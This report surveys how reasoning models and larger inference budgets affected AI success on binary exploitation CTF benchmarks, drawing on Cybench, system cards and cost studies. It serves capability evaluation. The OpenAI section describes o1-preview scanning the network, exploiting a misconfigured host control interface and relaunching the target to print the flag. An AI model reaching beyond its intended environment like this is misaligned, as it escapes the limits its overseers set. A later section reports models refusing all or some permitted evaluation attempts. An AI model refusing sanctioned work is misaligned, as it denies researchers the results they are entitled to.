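# How reasoning models and extra inference compute changed AI success at binary exploitation

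## What a binary exploitation challenge asks and how extra compute can be spent on it

Binary exploitation means taking control of a compiled program through a flaw in how it handles memory. Hacking contests call puzzles of this kind "pwn". AI researchers use them to test language models because a computer can check whether the solver got in. Between 2024 and late 2026, developers trained reasoning models, which produce a long chain of thought before they answer or act. Over the same period, evaluators gave models far more inference compute, which is the computation used to work on a task rather than to train the model. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) stopped each attempt at a task after 15 steps, while *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) allowed a nominal 1,000 calls to the model. Success rates also rose, but it is not obvious how much of the rise came from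 better models, how much came from bigger compute budgets, or what the models did with the extra compute.

### From a flaw to the flag

Binary exploitation, or pwn, is one of six categories that Zhang and colleagues list for capture-the-flag (CTF) contests, along with cryptography, web security, reverse engineering, forensics and a miscellaneous group. In every category, the solver has to retrieve a secret string called the flag. For a pwn task, the organisers typically hand out a copy of the vulnerable program with a dummy flag in it and run the same program on a server that holds the real one. Solvers can take the copy apart, but they score only if their attack works on the server. The 40 tasks in *Cybench* vary widely in difficulty, with the fastest human team taking 2 minutes on the easiest and 24 hours and 54 minutes on the hardest.

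A simple overflow is one example of the flaw in a pwn task. Suppose a program asks for a name and sets aside 16 bytes of memory for it, but the programmer forgot to check the name's length. A ten-letter name fits, but a sixty-letter name spills into the adjacent memory, where the program stores its return address, the location in the code where it should resume after reading the name. The extra letters overwrite that address, so the program jumps to a location that holds no usable code, and the operating system shuts it down.

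This is memory corruption, a program error that lets input overwrite or misuse memory that was not meant to be exposed. The sixty-letter name is a proof of concept (PoC), an input that triggers the flaw and crashes the program. It does not yet give the visitor control, but the crash shows that the visitor's input determines where the program goes next. A visitor who works out which letters overwrite the return address can choose where it goes.

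A full solution therefore has several stages. The solver finds the flaw, usually by reading machine code, and triggers it. Next, the solver turns the crash into a primitive, a controlled ability such as reading or writing memory at a chosen address. The solver then uses one or more primitives to make the program run something useful, and finally reads the flag. Wijayadi and colleagues use a nearly identical sequence of "dependent milestones": trigger, memory corruption, controlled primitive, objective. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes the same progression, from an overflow of a few bytes to arbitrary memory reads and writes, and then to running code.

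Standard defences put most of the difficulty in the middle of the chain. A stack canary is a secret value that the compiler places in front of the return address. The program checks it before returning and aborts if it has changed, so the sixty-letter name no longer works. Address randomisation moves code and data to unpredictable places, so a solver who can redirect the program does not know where to send it. Getting past either defence often takes another primitive, such as a leak that reveals the secret value or an address. The solver must then use the two primitives in the right order, and the exploit fails if either goes wrong. Crashing a program is therefore much easier than controlling it. The strongest agent in *CyberBinGym* triggered the target flaw in 88% of tasks and completed an exploit in 20%.

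Chains also distort how progress looks, because a solver that has mastered four of five stages still scores zero. A solver that gets through each of the five stages 80% of the time completes the whole chain about 33% of the time. Raising the success rate per stage to 95% raises the completion rate to 77%, so a moderate improvement in each skill can look like a leap in the final score.

Benchmarks start at different points in the chain. Wang and colleagues give the agent a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, so the agent has to turn a crash into control of the program. Wijayadi and colleagues supply only the compiled program and its patched version, so the agent has to find the flaw as well. Benchmarks also differ in what a failure means. Zhang and colleagues include a working solution script with every task, so a solution is known to exist. Wang and colleagues use flaws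 in real software and acknowledge that some may be impossible to exploit, however much effort is spent.

### How an agent works on the task

A language model on its own only produces text. The scaffold is the software around it that gives it tools, runs its commands and manages its memory. Together, the model and scaffold make an agent. Zhang and colleagues describe the agent's work as a loop of three operations. The model reads its memory and writes a response that contains a command (act). The scaffold runs the command in a sandboxed computer and collects the output (execute), then adds the response and the output to the memory (update). In one attempt, or trajectory, the agent repeats this loop on a single task until it succeeds, gives up or runs out of budget.

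In *Cybench*, each response had five fields: a reflection on the last output, a plan with its current status, a thought about what to do next, a log of earlier commands, and the command itself. The model could see only the opening prompt and the last three rounds. By round eight, it could no longer see an address it had found in round four unless it had kept copying the address into its plan. This severely handicapped the model on a task whose last stage depends on details from the first, and it partly explains the low scores from that period.

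On the overflow above, the loop might begin with the model suspecting that nothing checks the length of the name and sending a very long one. The program crashes. The model runs it again under a debugger, a tool that pauses a program and displays its memory, and sees that the program tried to jump to an address made up of letters from the name. Within seconds, the model has confirmed that its input reaches the return address. If a canary had stopped the program, the model could have learned that from the different error message.

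Few kinds of work give feedback this quick and specific without a human judge. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, considers such feedback one reason extra compute helps more in some fields than in others. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, such as by testing an exploit. By contrast, on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual budget.

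Feedback becomes less informative in the later stages of an exploit. A crash is evidence about corruption that has already happened, but much weaker evidence about whether a useful primitive is within reach, and an agent can collect crashes for hours without getting closer to one. Feedback also depends on the target. Wang and colleagues point out that debugging the Linux kernel needs a specialised set-up and that a crash there leaves little to examine.

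### Four ways to spend compute

An evaluator with a larger budget can let the model think more before each action. Many reasoning models have a setting for this, called reasoning effort. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) allowed up to 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning per model call and kept that limit separate from the budget for the whole attempt. On the overflow task, the model could use extra thinking to work out the memory layout before sending any input.

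The evaluator can instead use serial compute, which means letting the attempt run longer, with more commands and more outputs to learn from. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) lists caps on turns, tokens, time and spending as the usual limits, but a given amount of one does not correspond to a fixed amount of another. One run in *CyberBinGym* took 30 minutes but made only 29 calls to the model, because a single command that translated two programs back into readable code took almost eight minutes. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, caps the cost in dollars and does not tell the agents the cap.

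Token budgets generally count what a model reads as well as what it writes. In the tests by McFadyen and colleagues, the budget covers input, output and reasoning, and reaches 50 million tokens for CTF tasks. If each call resends the accumulated history, an agent with 100,000 tokens of history uses up 50 million in roughly 500 calls, so the budget is smaller than it sounds. Until recently, longer attempts helped little. AISI reports that many earlier models plateaued quickly because they struggled to keep track of their state, recover from failures and plan far ahead.

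Parallel compute is spent on several independent attempts. Each starts with a clean copy of the task and an empty history, so no discoveries or mistaken beliefs carry over from the others. Extra attempts help only if someone can pick out the good one. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem on a set of mathematics problems. At least one answer was right for 82.9% of the problems at 100 samples, and for 98.44% at 10,000. But when majority voting or a scoring model had to choose the final answer, the best improvement over that range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. In CTF tasks, a successful attempt is easy to identify, even among a thousand failures, because its flag matches the correct one.

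Finally, the evaluator can accept more submissions within one attempt and tell the agent whether each was correct. In *Cybench*, a submitted answer ended the attempt, right or wrong. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions. They told the agent whether each answer was correct in one condition and only that it had been saved in the other. A separate model ended the attempt after three submissions in a row that were essentially the same.

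For pwn tasks, this last option probably matters least. An agent won't guess a random flag, and running the exploit already gives it most of the information a grader could. The option would mainly help an agent that submits the dummy flag from its local copy. There is little evidence on this, though. All the cyber runs that McFadyen and colleagues include gave feedback on correctness, so they left those runs out of their analysis of what feedback contributes.

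### Outlasting the context window

Long attempts are limited by the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once. The smallest window among the models that McFadyen and colleagues tested was 200,000 tokens, which an agent reading machine code and debugger output can fill well before it has an exploit. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) distinguishes two remedies. Truncation discards the oldest part of the history, while compaction replaces the history with a shorter version, often written by a model, from which the agent continues.

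*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes the common procedure. When the history nears the context limit, the scaffold asks the model to summarise its work so far, discards the old context and starts a new one from the summary. Most scaffolds do this at 90–95% of the window. McFadyen and colleagues did it at 130,000 tokens. An attempt can repeat this many times, which is how it can use a budget of tens of millions of tokens.

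The summary loses some kinds of information more than others. Salle and colleagues varied the compaction threshold on long programming and research tasks. For two models with windows of a million tokens, the scores hardly changed. GPT-5.3-Codex, with a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on a test of reproducing research papers when compaction came at 160,000 tokens, and about 0.60 when it came at 260,000 or later. They attribute the generally mild effect to the agent's progress being stored in files on disk, which it can read again. Information that existed only in the conversation was preserved less well. On one benchmark, the first summary already dropped about one of the task's three rules against cheating.

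Salle and colleagues did not test exploitation, but the pattern suggests that a half-finished exploit script would survive compaction, while the knowledge that an approach failed, and why, would survive only if the summary or a notes file included it. An agent that loses this knowledge may repeat an experiment it has already run.

### Counting success over several attempts

With several attempts per task, "solve rate" is ambiguous, and researchers usually report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. If each attempt at a single task succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 10%, ten attempts give 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

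The formula applies to a single task, and using a benchmark's average success rate in it can give a badly wrong result. If every task has a 10% chance of being solved per attempt, ten attempts solve about 65% of the tasks. If the model always solves the same tenth of the tasks and never solves the others, the average is also 10%, but ten attempts still solve only 10%. Real benchmarks fall between these cases, as in the middle column here, where half the tasks have a 19% chance per attempt and half have a 1% chance.

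| Attempts per task | Every task at 10% | Half at 19%, half at 1% | One in ten always, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 25% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 49% | 10% |
| 30 | 96% | 63% | 10% |

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) worked out the general case. The chance that every attempt at a given task fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average failure rate across a benchmark can fall much more slowly, following a power law, if enough tasks have success chances close to zero. For example, if success chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of 50%, one task in eleven is still unsolved after ten attempts. If every task had a success chance of exactly 50%, about one in a thousand would still be unsolved.

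Because p can't be observed directly, pass@k has to be estimated from a handful of runs. Brown and colleagues use a standard estimator, which takes every possible group of k runs from the N runs of a task and reports the share of groups that contain at least one success. With five runs and one success, six of the ten possible groups of three include the successful run, so the estimate of pass@3 is 60%. The estimate is unreliable when N is small. A task with a true success chance of 10% yields no success in five runs 59% of the time, so five failures do little to show whether a task is beyond the model or whether the model would solve it with more tries. Much of the argument over what extra compute does depends on that distinction.

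### Planning or persistence

There are two broad explanations for why reasoning models with more compute solve more of these tasks. One is that the model plans better, choosing a sound strategy for the exploit and revising it when the evidence goes against it. The other is that the model keeps trying variants until one works, and more compute lets it try more of them.

Suppose the program in the overflow example now has a canary. A solver that plans sees the program abort, concludes that a longer name will never reach the return address undetected, and looks for a leak or other data worth overwriting. A solver that is only persistent sends names of different lengths and contents, and may still succeed if one of them happens to expose something useful. Wijayadi and colleagues saw something like this contrast in selected runs they compared. Successful agents tracked what a corruption allowed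 them to do next, while unsuccessful ones often stopped at a crash or held on to hypotheses that the program's behaviour had already contradicted. AISI also warns that, past some point, larger step budgets only prolong runs in which the model has made a fatal error or gone down a fruitless path.

Persistence and planning overlap more than their definitions suggest. Some sound plans include brute force. When randomisation leaves only a few possible values for an address, a competent solver may run the same exploit until a guess is correct, and Wang and colleagues report agents that did this. Fifty attempts can also be both persistent and planned if each one responds to the last crash.

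The ways of spending compute also do not correspond exactly to the two explanations, though some fit one better than the other. More thinking per action should mainly help planning, since it adds no new interaction with the program. Gains from independent attempts should mainly reflect persistence, because the model carries nothing over from one attempt to the next, although a fresh start can also lead it to a better plan. A longer attempt could help with either planning or persistence, so a score that rises with the token budget is compatible with both explanations. Telling them apart requires comparisons that change one kind of spending while holding the tasks and the model fixed.

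## The first reasoning models on capture-the-flag tasks, 2024 to mid-2025

Early comparisons of reasoning models with ordinary language models did not isolate the effect of any one kind of inference compute. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and evaluators mostly ran it on existing capture-the-flag tasks, with limits designed for ordinary models. Few of those tasks involved binary exploitation.

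### Two pwn tasks in Cybench

Only two of the 40 tasks in Cybench, which Zhang and colleagues published in August 2024, are pwn tasks. The rest are 16 cryptography, eight web security, six reverse engineering, four forensics and four miscellaneous tasks. The fastest human team took 42 minutes on one pwn task, Network Tools, and 75 minutes on the other, Delulu.

A model had only 15 steps, and at each one it could read up to 6,000 tokens and write up to 2,000. With the 2,000-token limit, o1-preview often returned an empty response, presumably because its reasoning had used up the allowance, so Zhang and colleagues raised its writing limit to 32,768 tokens.

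With one attempt per task, the reasoning model o1-preview solved 10% of the tasks, the same as Claude 3 Opus and fewer than GPT-4o (12.5%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (17.5%). None of the eight models tested solved either pwn task, or any other task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also failed both pwn tasks in a further run that gave them three attempts.

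Zhang and colleagues also split each task into subtasks, which are questions leading up to the flag, and allowed five steps per subtask. Models can therefore earn partial credit on tasks where their main score is zero. On Network Tools, GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3 Opus each answered three of the four questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two, but none of them got the flag. On Delulu, no model answered any questions.

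Across all 40 tasks, o1-preview had the best subtask score, at 46.8%, against 43.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 28.7% for GPT-4o. Its lead over GPT-4o came almost entirely from answering more often. It submitted an answer within five steps on 78% of the questions, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, and about 60% of each model's submitted answers were right.

By 2026, the strongest models had saturated Cybench.

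### The same tasks with more steps

In December 2024, the American and British governments' AI safety institutes published a joint test of the full version of OpenAI's o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The American institute reran Cybench with ten attempts per task and up to 100 messages per attempt, each with one tool call. It also gave the agents a decompiler, which turns machine code back into readable code, and fixed bugs in some tasks.

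None of the five models solved Network Tools, still, in 50 attempts overall. On Delulu, o1 succeeded in every attempt and GPT-4o in none. Of the other three models (o1-preview and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet), one solved it in nine of ten attempts and another in one, so at least one non-reasoning model could solve it. At least one model that had failed Delulu under the original limits also solved it this time. That model had not changed, so the improvement came from the new set-up or from luck over more attempts. The test can't separate the effect of the extra steps from the effects of the decompiler and the bug fixes.

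Over the whole benchmark, o1 solved 45% of the tasks in at least one of ten attempts, against 35% for the best of the other models, but the three tasks that only o1 solved were all in cryptography. On the British institute's own 47 tasks, o1 had no advantage. It solved 36% of the tasks at cybersecurity apprentice level, while the best of the other models solved 46%. It also failed all ten attempts at a beginners' task called *my first pwnie*, which both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved once.

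Models have since become far better at pwn. According to *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026), they solved every pwn task except one Linux kernel problem in the 2026 qualifiers of DiceCTF, a contest known for its difficult pwn category.

### OpenAI's results by difficulty level

OpenAI runs its own collection of contest tasks and publishes the results in system cards, which describe how it tested a model before release. For GPT-4o, it used 172 tasks in four categories. For o1-preview, it used a different set of over a hundred tasks in five categories and allowed up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt, according to the September 2024 edition of the *o1 system card*. Later results come from the December 2024 edition of that card and from the *o3 and o4 mini system card* of April 2025. The percentages below are the shares of tasks that a model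 solved in at least one attempt.

| Model and date of results | Attempts | High school | Collegiate | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2024 | 10 | 19% | 0% | 1% |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | 12 | 43% | 0% | 7.3% |
| o1-preview, rescored December 2024 | 12 | 50% | 25% | 16% |
| o1, December 2024 | 12 | 46% | 13% | 13% |
| o4-mini, April 2025 | 12 | 80% | 55% | 41% |
| o3, April 2025 | 12 | 89% | 68% | 59% |

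In its first results, o1-preview scored 24 points higher than GPT-4o on high-school tasks, about 6 points higher on professional ones and the same on collegiate ones. Seven months later, o3 led GPT-4o by 70 points on high-school tasks, 58 on professional ones and 68 on collegiate ones. The two extra attempts can explain little of a gap that large, though its exact size is uncertain because the tasks changed.

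None of these cards gives a separate score for binary exploitation (pwn). The set used for the reasoning models includes pwn tasks, but OpenAI reports only the total score at each difficulty level. If pwn made up less than 41% of the professional tasks, o3 could have scored its 59% without solving any pwn tasks. That is unlikely, but the published figures don't rule it out.

The two rows for o1-preview suggest that other scores in the table may also depend on how OpenAI ran or scored the test. The model's collegiate score rose from 0% to 25% between September and December, a larger gain than most people would expect from a new model, and OpenAI attributes the difference to an updated evaluation method. Under the new method, o1 scored lower than o1-preview, which OpenAI attributes mainly to o1-preview's better instruction-following. It is also unclear how well the o1 row represents the model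 that customers got. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that most of the card's tests used something other than the released model.

Most of the solutions that o1-preview and o1-mini found to the harder tasks used shortcuts the contest organisers had not foreseen, instead of exploiting the intended flaw. In one attempt, the server that o1-preview was supposed to attack had failed to start. The model searched the network, found a misconfigured control interface on the machine running the test, and used it to start a new copy of the server that printed the flag. OpenAI had not intended this. It is a striking example of planning around an obstacle, but little evidence of skill with memory corruption.

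In these attempts, OpenAI found o1-preview and o1-mini better than GPT-4o at breaking a task into parts and revising a plan that had failed. But they sometimes stuck with a failed strategy or carried out the right idea badly. By contrast, Pattern Labs, a security company that tested o3 for OpenAI, found that o3 did some strategic planning but sometimes mistook a small setback for a serious failure and changed its whole strategy. A model that does this wastes a longer attempt, because it abandons work that was nearly finished.

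OpenAI attributes the jump from o1 to o3 to better tool use and the ability to make use of long attempts. If that is right, much of the gain came from how the models acted over many steps, not only from more thought before each one. By August 2025, such results were no longer limited to closed models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download, came second to o3 on collegiate tasks.

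### Triggering memory errors in a web server

*HonestCyberEval* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2024) is a narrower test that gives more evidence about memory corruption. It asked models to trigger 14 flaws that the organisers of a security competition had planted in Nginx, a widely used web server. Most were memory errors such as overflows. The model received the vulnerable source code and the type of error to cause, then had to write an input that caused it. After a failure, it saw the program's output and criticised its own attempt before trying again. It had up to five attempts per run and up to three runs, for a maximum of 15 attempts.

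The results, which include models released as late as February 2025, favour reasoning models, but not uniformly.

| Model | Flaws triggered, of 14 |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 13 |
| o3-mini | 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 10 |
| o1 | 9 |
| GPT-4.5 | 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 5 |
| o1-mini | 1 |

Every model had the same number of tries, so more attempts can't explain the gap between o1-preview and GPT-4o. In early trials, Ristea and Mavroudis found that going beyond five rounds of self-correction did not help. But o1-preview did more thinking per try, taking 77 seconds on average to write an input, against 18 for GPT-4o. Triggering one flaw required a web address more than 2,000 characters long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the vulnerable part of the server but never made the address long enough, while o1-preview did.

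This is the best early evidence that reasoning helps with memory errors, but it has two large gaps. The reasoning model o1-mini, released the same month as o1-preview, succeeded only once, which shows that long reasoning was not enough by itself. The task also stopped at a proof of concept, well short of taking control of the program.

### A small model ahead of larger ones

In mid-2025, Peters (2025), a software engineer working at his own expense, asked how long a cyber task models could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. He borrowed the method from METR, a research organisation that had done the same for software engineering. The method fits a curve for each model:

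P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − β)))

Here θ is the model's ability, β is the difficulty of the task, and *a* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get harder. The time a human needs is a proxy for difficulty. The model has a 50% chance of success when a task's difficulty equals its ability, and the time a human needs for such a task is the model's "time horizon".

Peters combined five sets of tasks, ranging from half-second terminal commands to the 25-hour task in Cybench. Three of the sets were CTF tasks, which included pwn among other categories. He found that the best models of 2025 had a horizon of about six minutes and that the horizon had doubled roughly every five months. The small reasoning model o4-mini did slightly better than two larger reasoning models, o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

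He checked the logs for grading errors, found none, and concluded that the order was most likely statistical noise. That seems right, since o4-mini had solved only a few more tasks and each model had one attempt per task. The Pattern Labs tests also suggest that the two OpenAI models were close. Each solved 23 of 36 challenges, with o3 solving more of the easy ones and o4-mini more of the medium ones.

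The six-minute figure depends heavily on the budget. Peters stopped each attempt after 15 tool calls on InterCode-CTF, a set of introductory tasks for students, and after 25 on the two harder CTF sets. An agent on a pwn task can easily use 15 calls reading the program and running it under a debugger. Peters lists the cap on calls and the single attempts as limitations, and notes that he estimated most of the human times with help from an AI model. The UK institute has since found that much larger budgets raise scores.

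### What changed along with reasoning

None of these comparisons changed the amount of reasoning while keeping the model fixed. OpenAI's o-series models differed from GPT-4o in both their training and how long they reasoned, and o3 differed from o1 in the same two ways. Even Ristea and Mavroudis, who kept the tasks and the number of tries fixed, ran o1 and o3-mini only at high reasoning effort.

Later models may also have had more of the solutions in their training data. Most of the contest tasks are public, and solvers often post their solutions. Zhang and colleagues cite a test in which a version of Claude 3 beat the median human score on the 2022 finals of a student contest but scored zero on the 2023 finals, which took place after its training data ended. Peters considers it nearly certain that many of his tasks were in the training data of the models he tested. A newer model's better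 results could therefore come partly from memorized solutions rather than better planning.

A shared scaffold can still favour one model over another. When Zhang and colleagues replaced single commands with a continuous terminal session, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's solve rate over three attempts rose from 17.5% to 20%, while GPT-4o's fell from 17.5% to 10%. METR found a larger scaffold effect when it tested o1-preview on a range of agent tasks, including non-cyber ones, as reported in the September system card. The model did worse than existing public models in a basic scaffold, but matched the best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in one that chose among several proposed actions at each step. METR judged that only a small share of the remaining failures reflected fundamental limits of the model.

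Small budgets probably hid some of the reasoning models' advantage as well. In the American institute's run of Cybench, o1 was no better than the best of the other models at solving tasks within a few messages. It took the lead later because it kept solving new tasks after the others had mostly levelled off. Cybench's original cap of 15 steps would have cut off many of those late successes and made the models look more alike than they were.

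## Anthropic's binary exploitation tests and live competitions, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic's system cards for Claude report a separate pwn score, unlike OpenAI's early cards. But Anthropic's set of pwn challenges is small, and the scores mostly show whether a model solved a challenge at least once in 30 attempts.

### Nine challenges, thirty attempts each

Anthropic's May 2025 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes nine pwn challenges: five easy, two medium and two hard. Anthropic estimates that one person would need less than an hour and a half for an easy challenge, up to four hours for a medium one and much longer for a hard one, but calls these estimates very rough. The models worked on a Linux system with standard hacking tools, including a decompiler and a library for writing exploits.

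| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 5 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 9 |

These are pass@30 results. Anthropic gives no per-attempt success rates for pwn, and the table is consistent with very different ones. If Opus 4 solved each of its five challenges exactly once, it succeeded in 5 of 270 attempts, or about 2%. One attempt per challenge would then usually have solved nothing, so almost the whole score came from repetition. If it succeeded on every attempt at those five, its per-attempt rate was 56% and repetition added nothing.

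Opus 4 failed all 30 attempts at each hard challenge. A model with a 10% chance per attempt would do that only about 4% of the time, so Opus 4's chance was probably below 10% on each one. But the hard challenges were not necessarily beyond it, because a model with a 2% chance per attempt would fail all 30 more often than not.

Anthropic ran each model in its standard mode and, where possible, in an extended thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before it responds. The card gives only one pwn score per model, so readers can't compare the two modes directly to see what reasoning adds.

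Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, published that November, describes the same nine challenges, again with 30 attempts, but its chart of pwn results covers only seven of them. The text gives neither the number solved nor a per-attempt rate. Anthropic also notes that for many of its tests of dangerous capabilities, it reports the score of whichever training version of the model did best, which may not be the version it released.

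Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, solved five of seven pwn challenges. Sonnet 4 had solved three of nine, so the newer model solved at least two that the older one had failed. Improvement is less clear for Anthropic's larger models. Anthropic describes Opus 4.6 as comparable to Sonnet 4.6 in this category, but Opus 4 had already solved five of the nine challenges. If it failed both of the challenges missing from the later results, it too would have scored five of seven.

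Sonnet 4.6 also did worst on pwn. It solved every web, reverse engineering and network challenge, and 16 of 18 cryptography challenges, compared with 8 of 22 for Opus 4.

### How Opus 4 went about it

Anthropic ran the May 2025 tests with Pattern Labs, which had also tested o3 for OpenAI and has since renamed itself Irregular. Irregular's *From Scripts to Strategy* reports that Opus 4 solved 31 of 48 challenges across all categories (65%) and Sonnet 4 solved 25 (52%). The category scores in Anthropic's card also add up to 31 and 25, but the card lists 58 challenges in those categories, which would put Opus 4 at 53%.

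The models also differed in method. In one web challenge, the site identified visitors by a number between 0 and 999, so an attacker could get in by brute force, trying every number. Claude Sonnet 3.7 focused too narrowly on the last file it had read, tried irrelevant attacks and almost never succeeded. Sonnet 4 listed generic website weaknesses and sometimes reached this attack by trial and error. Opus 4 read the source code, worked out that the numbers were guessable, and then tried them.

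Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025), which summarises the joint work, describes Opus 4 as adapting "instead of persisting with failed, unchanging approaches". Irregular also found that Opus 4 recognised when an approach wasn't working and switched to another, and that it built on earlier discoveries over many turns. In a second web challenge, models had to trick the site into leaking a file and then extract the flag from a PDF. Sonnet 3.7 succeeded in less than 1% of attempts, Sonnet 4 rarely, and Opus 4 in well over half.

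This supports the view that better planning drove the gains, but only for web challenges. Irregular gives no comparable example from binary exploitation and no count of how often each model changed its approach. Part of Opus 4's advantage also came from efficiency. The evaluators had told every model to run several information-gathering commands per turn. Sonnet 3.7 typically ran two or three simple ones, while Opus 4 ran longer chains and so had more information about the target before choosing an attack.

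Changing course did not always help, either. Sonnet 4 once tried to save a script in a folder that did not exist. It diagnosed the error and created the folder, but then abandoned the script and started on something else. Irregular found that small setbacks like this could still pull both models off task, and that they often picked the right tool but misread its output or gave it the wrong parameters.

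### Cybench reaches its ceiling

Anthropic does publish single-attempt success rates for Cybench, although only two of the benchmark's tasks are pwn. The first column of rates below comes from Anthropic's system cards for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. The second comes from the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic restricted to selected partners because of its hacking ability. *Section 3*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview card, transcribes the second column's values from the card's chart.

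| Model | Success per attempt, first reported | Success per attempt, April 2026 card |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | not included |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 100% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | not included | 100% |

Mythos Preview succeeded in all ten attempts at each of the 35 tasks that Anthropic ran, and Anthropic concluded that it could no longer use the benchmark to distinguish its best models. The older models' scores rose because Anthropic corrected grading errors in which the software had marked correct answers as wrong. Anthropic also dropped a few more tasks for technical reasons, which may also have contributed to the increase.

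Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of the tasks with ten attempts at each, about 16 points more than with one. If its chance of success had been 60% on every task, ten attempts would have solved practically all of them, so almost a quarter of the tasks must have been close to impossible for it. Sonnet 4.6 solved 90% with a single attempt, so using the newer model raised the score more than giving Sonnet 4.5 nine extra attempts. Similarly, Sonnet 3.7 had solved 35.9% with ten attempts, well below Sonnet 4.5's single-attempt rate.

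Sonnet 4.6 reached 100% with 30 attempts, which at first looked like a ten-point gain from repetition. Correcting the grading reduced that gain to about four points. Random grading errors look like unlucky attempts, and repeating the task hides both.

Anthropic tested Mythos Preview with extended thinking turned off but gave it a "think" tool, which it could call between actions to write out its reasoning. The 100% score therefore shows that the model could succeed without the standard thinking mode, but not that it could succeed without deliberation. To measure what the reasoning contributed, Anthropic would have had to compare runs with and without the tool on harder tasks, because a model that already solves every task has no room to improve.

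### What a solve costs

By mid-2026, a high score on Cybench was also cheap. In *Beyond Success Rate*, published in July 2026, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer gave each model three attempts at each of 39 Cybench tasks and stopped any attempt that cost more than $2.10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 94.1% of attempts, at $1.16 per solve.

That price is higher than the cost of one successful attempt because it is the bill for all three rounds divided by the average number of tasks solved in one round. Dividing the bill by the number of successful attempts gives about 39 cents. GPT-5.5 failed seven of its 117 attempts, and the software classed all seven as refusals, so it might have solved more if it had never refused.

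To see how much the last part of the budget helped, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer replayed the finished attempts and counted any that had cost more than 80 cents as failures.

| Model | Solve rate within $0.80 | Solve rate within $2.10 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 points |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 points |

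The number of attempts is fixed here, so extra money pays for longer attempts. The extra money helped Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheap model with downloadable weights, much more than it helped GPT-5.5, which had usually finished before using it. Part of the difference is price, since 80 cents buys far more tokens from a cheap model than an expensive one.

The two best models in the table also differed widely in how many tool calls they made. GPT-5.5 averaged about 21 per attempt and DeepSeek v4 Flash about 145, and the DeepSeek model was still finding some solutions after more than 800. *Beyond Success Rate* concludes that in offensive tasks, taking many actions can make up for lower quality in each one. This is some of the clearest evidence that persistence helps on CTF tasks, though an agent that makes 800 calls may also be planning along the way. At most two of the 39 tasks were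 pwn tasks, so it is unclear whether the same is true of binary exploitation.

Refusals can also affect scores more than differences in ability do. Claude Fable 5 refused in all 117 attempts and scored zero. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% in one run and 87.2% in another, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer don't attribute the whole change to the verification, because the dates and possibly the provider's systems also differed.

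### Picking the right bug in Firefox

The Mythos Preview card also includes a memory corruption test on which models' scores could differ more. Anthropic had previously used Opus 4.6 to find crashes in Firefox. It gave models 50 categories of these crashes and asked them to take control of the browser's JavaScript engine, the part that runs code from web pages. The engine ran without the sandbox and other defences that surround it in the real browser. Each model had five attempts per category, 250 in total, and was told to start from that category's crash.

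According to *Section 3*, Mythos Preview gained full control in 72.4% of attempts. It achieved at least a controlled crash in 84.0%, compared with 15.2% for Opus 4.6 and 4.4% for Sonnet 4.6. Each model had the same number of attempts, so extra attempts can't explain the gap.

Mythos Preview's choice of which bugs to exploit seems to have mattered a great deal. Almost all the successful attempts relied on the same two bugs, even when the model had started from a different crash. A model choosing at random would not repeatedly pick the same two, so Mythos Preview was evidently judging which crashes could yield a useful primitive.

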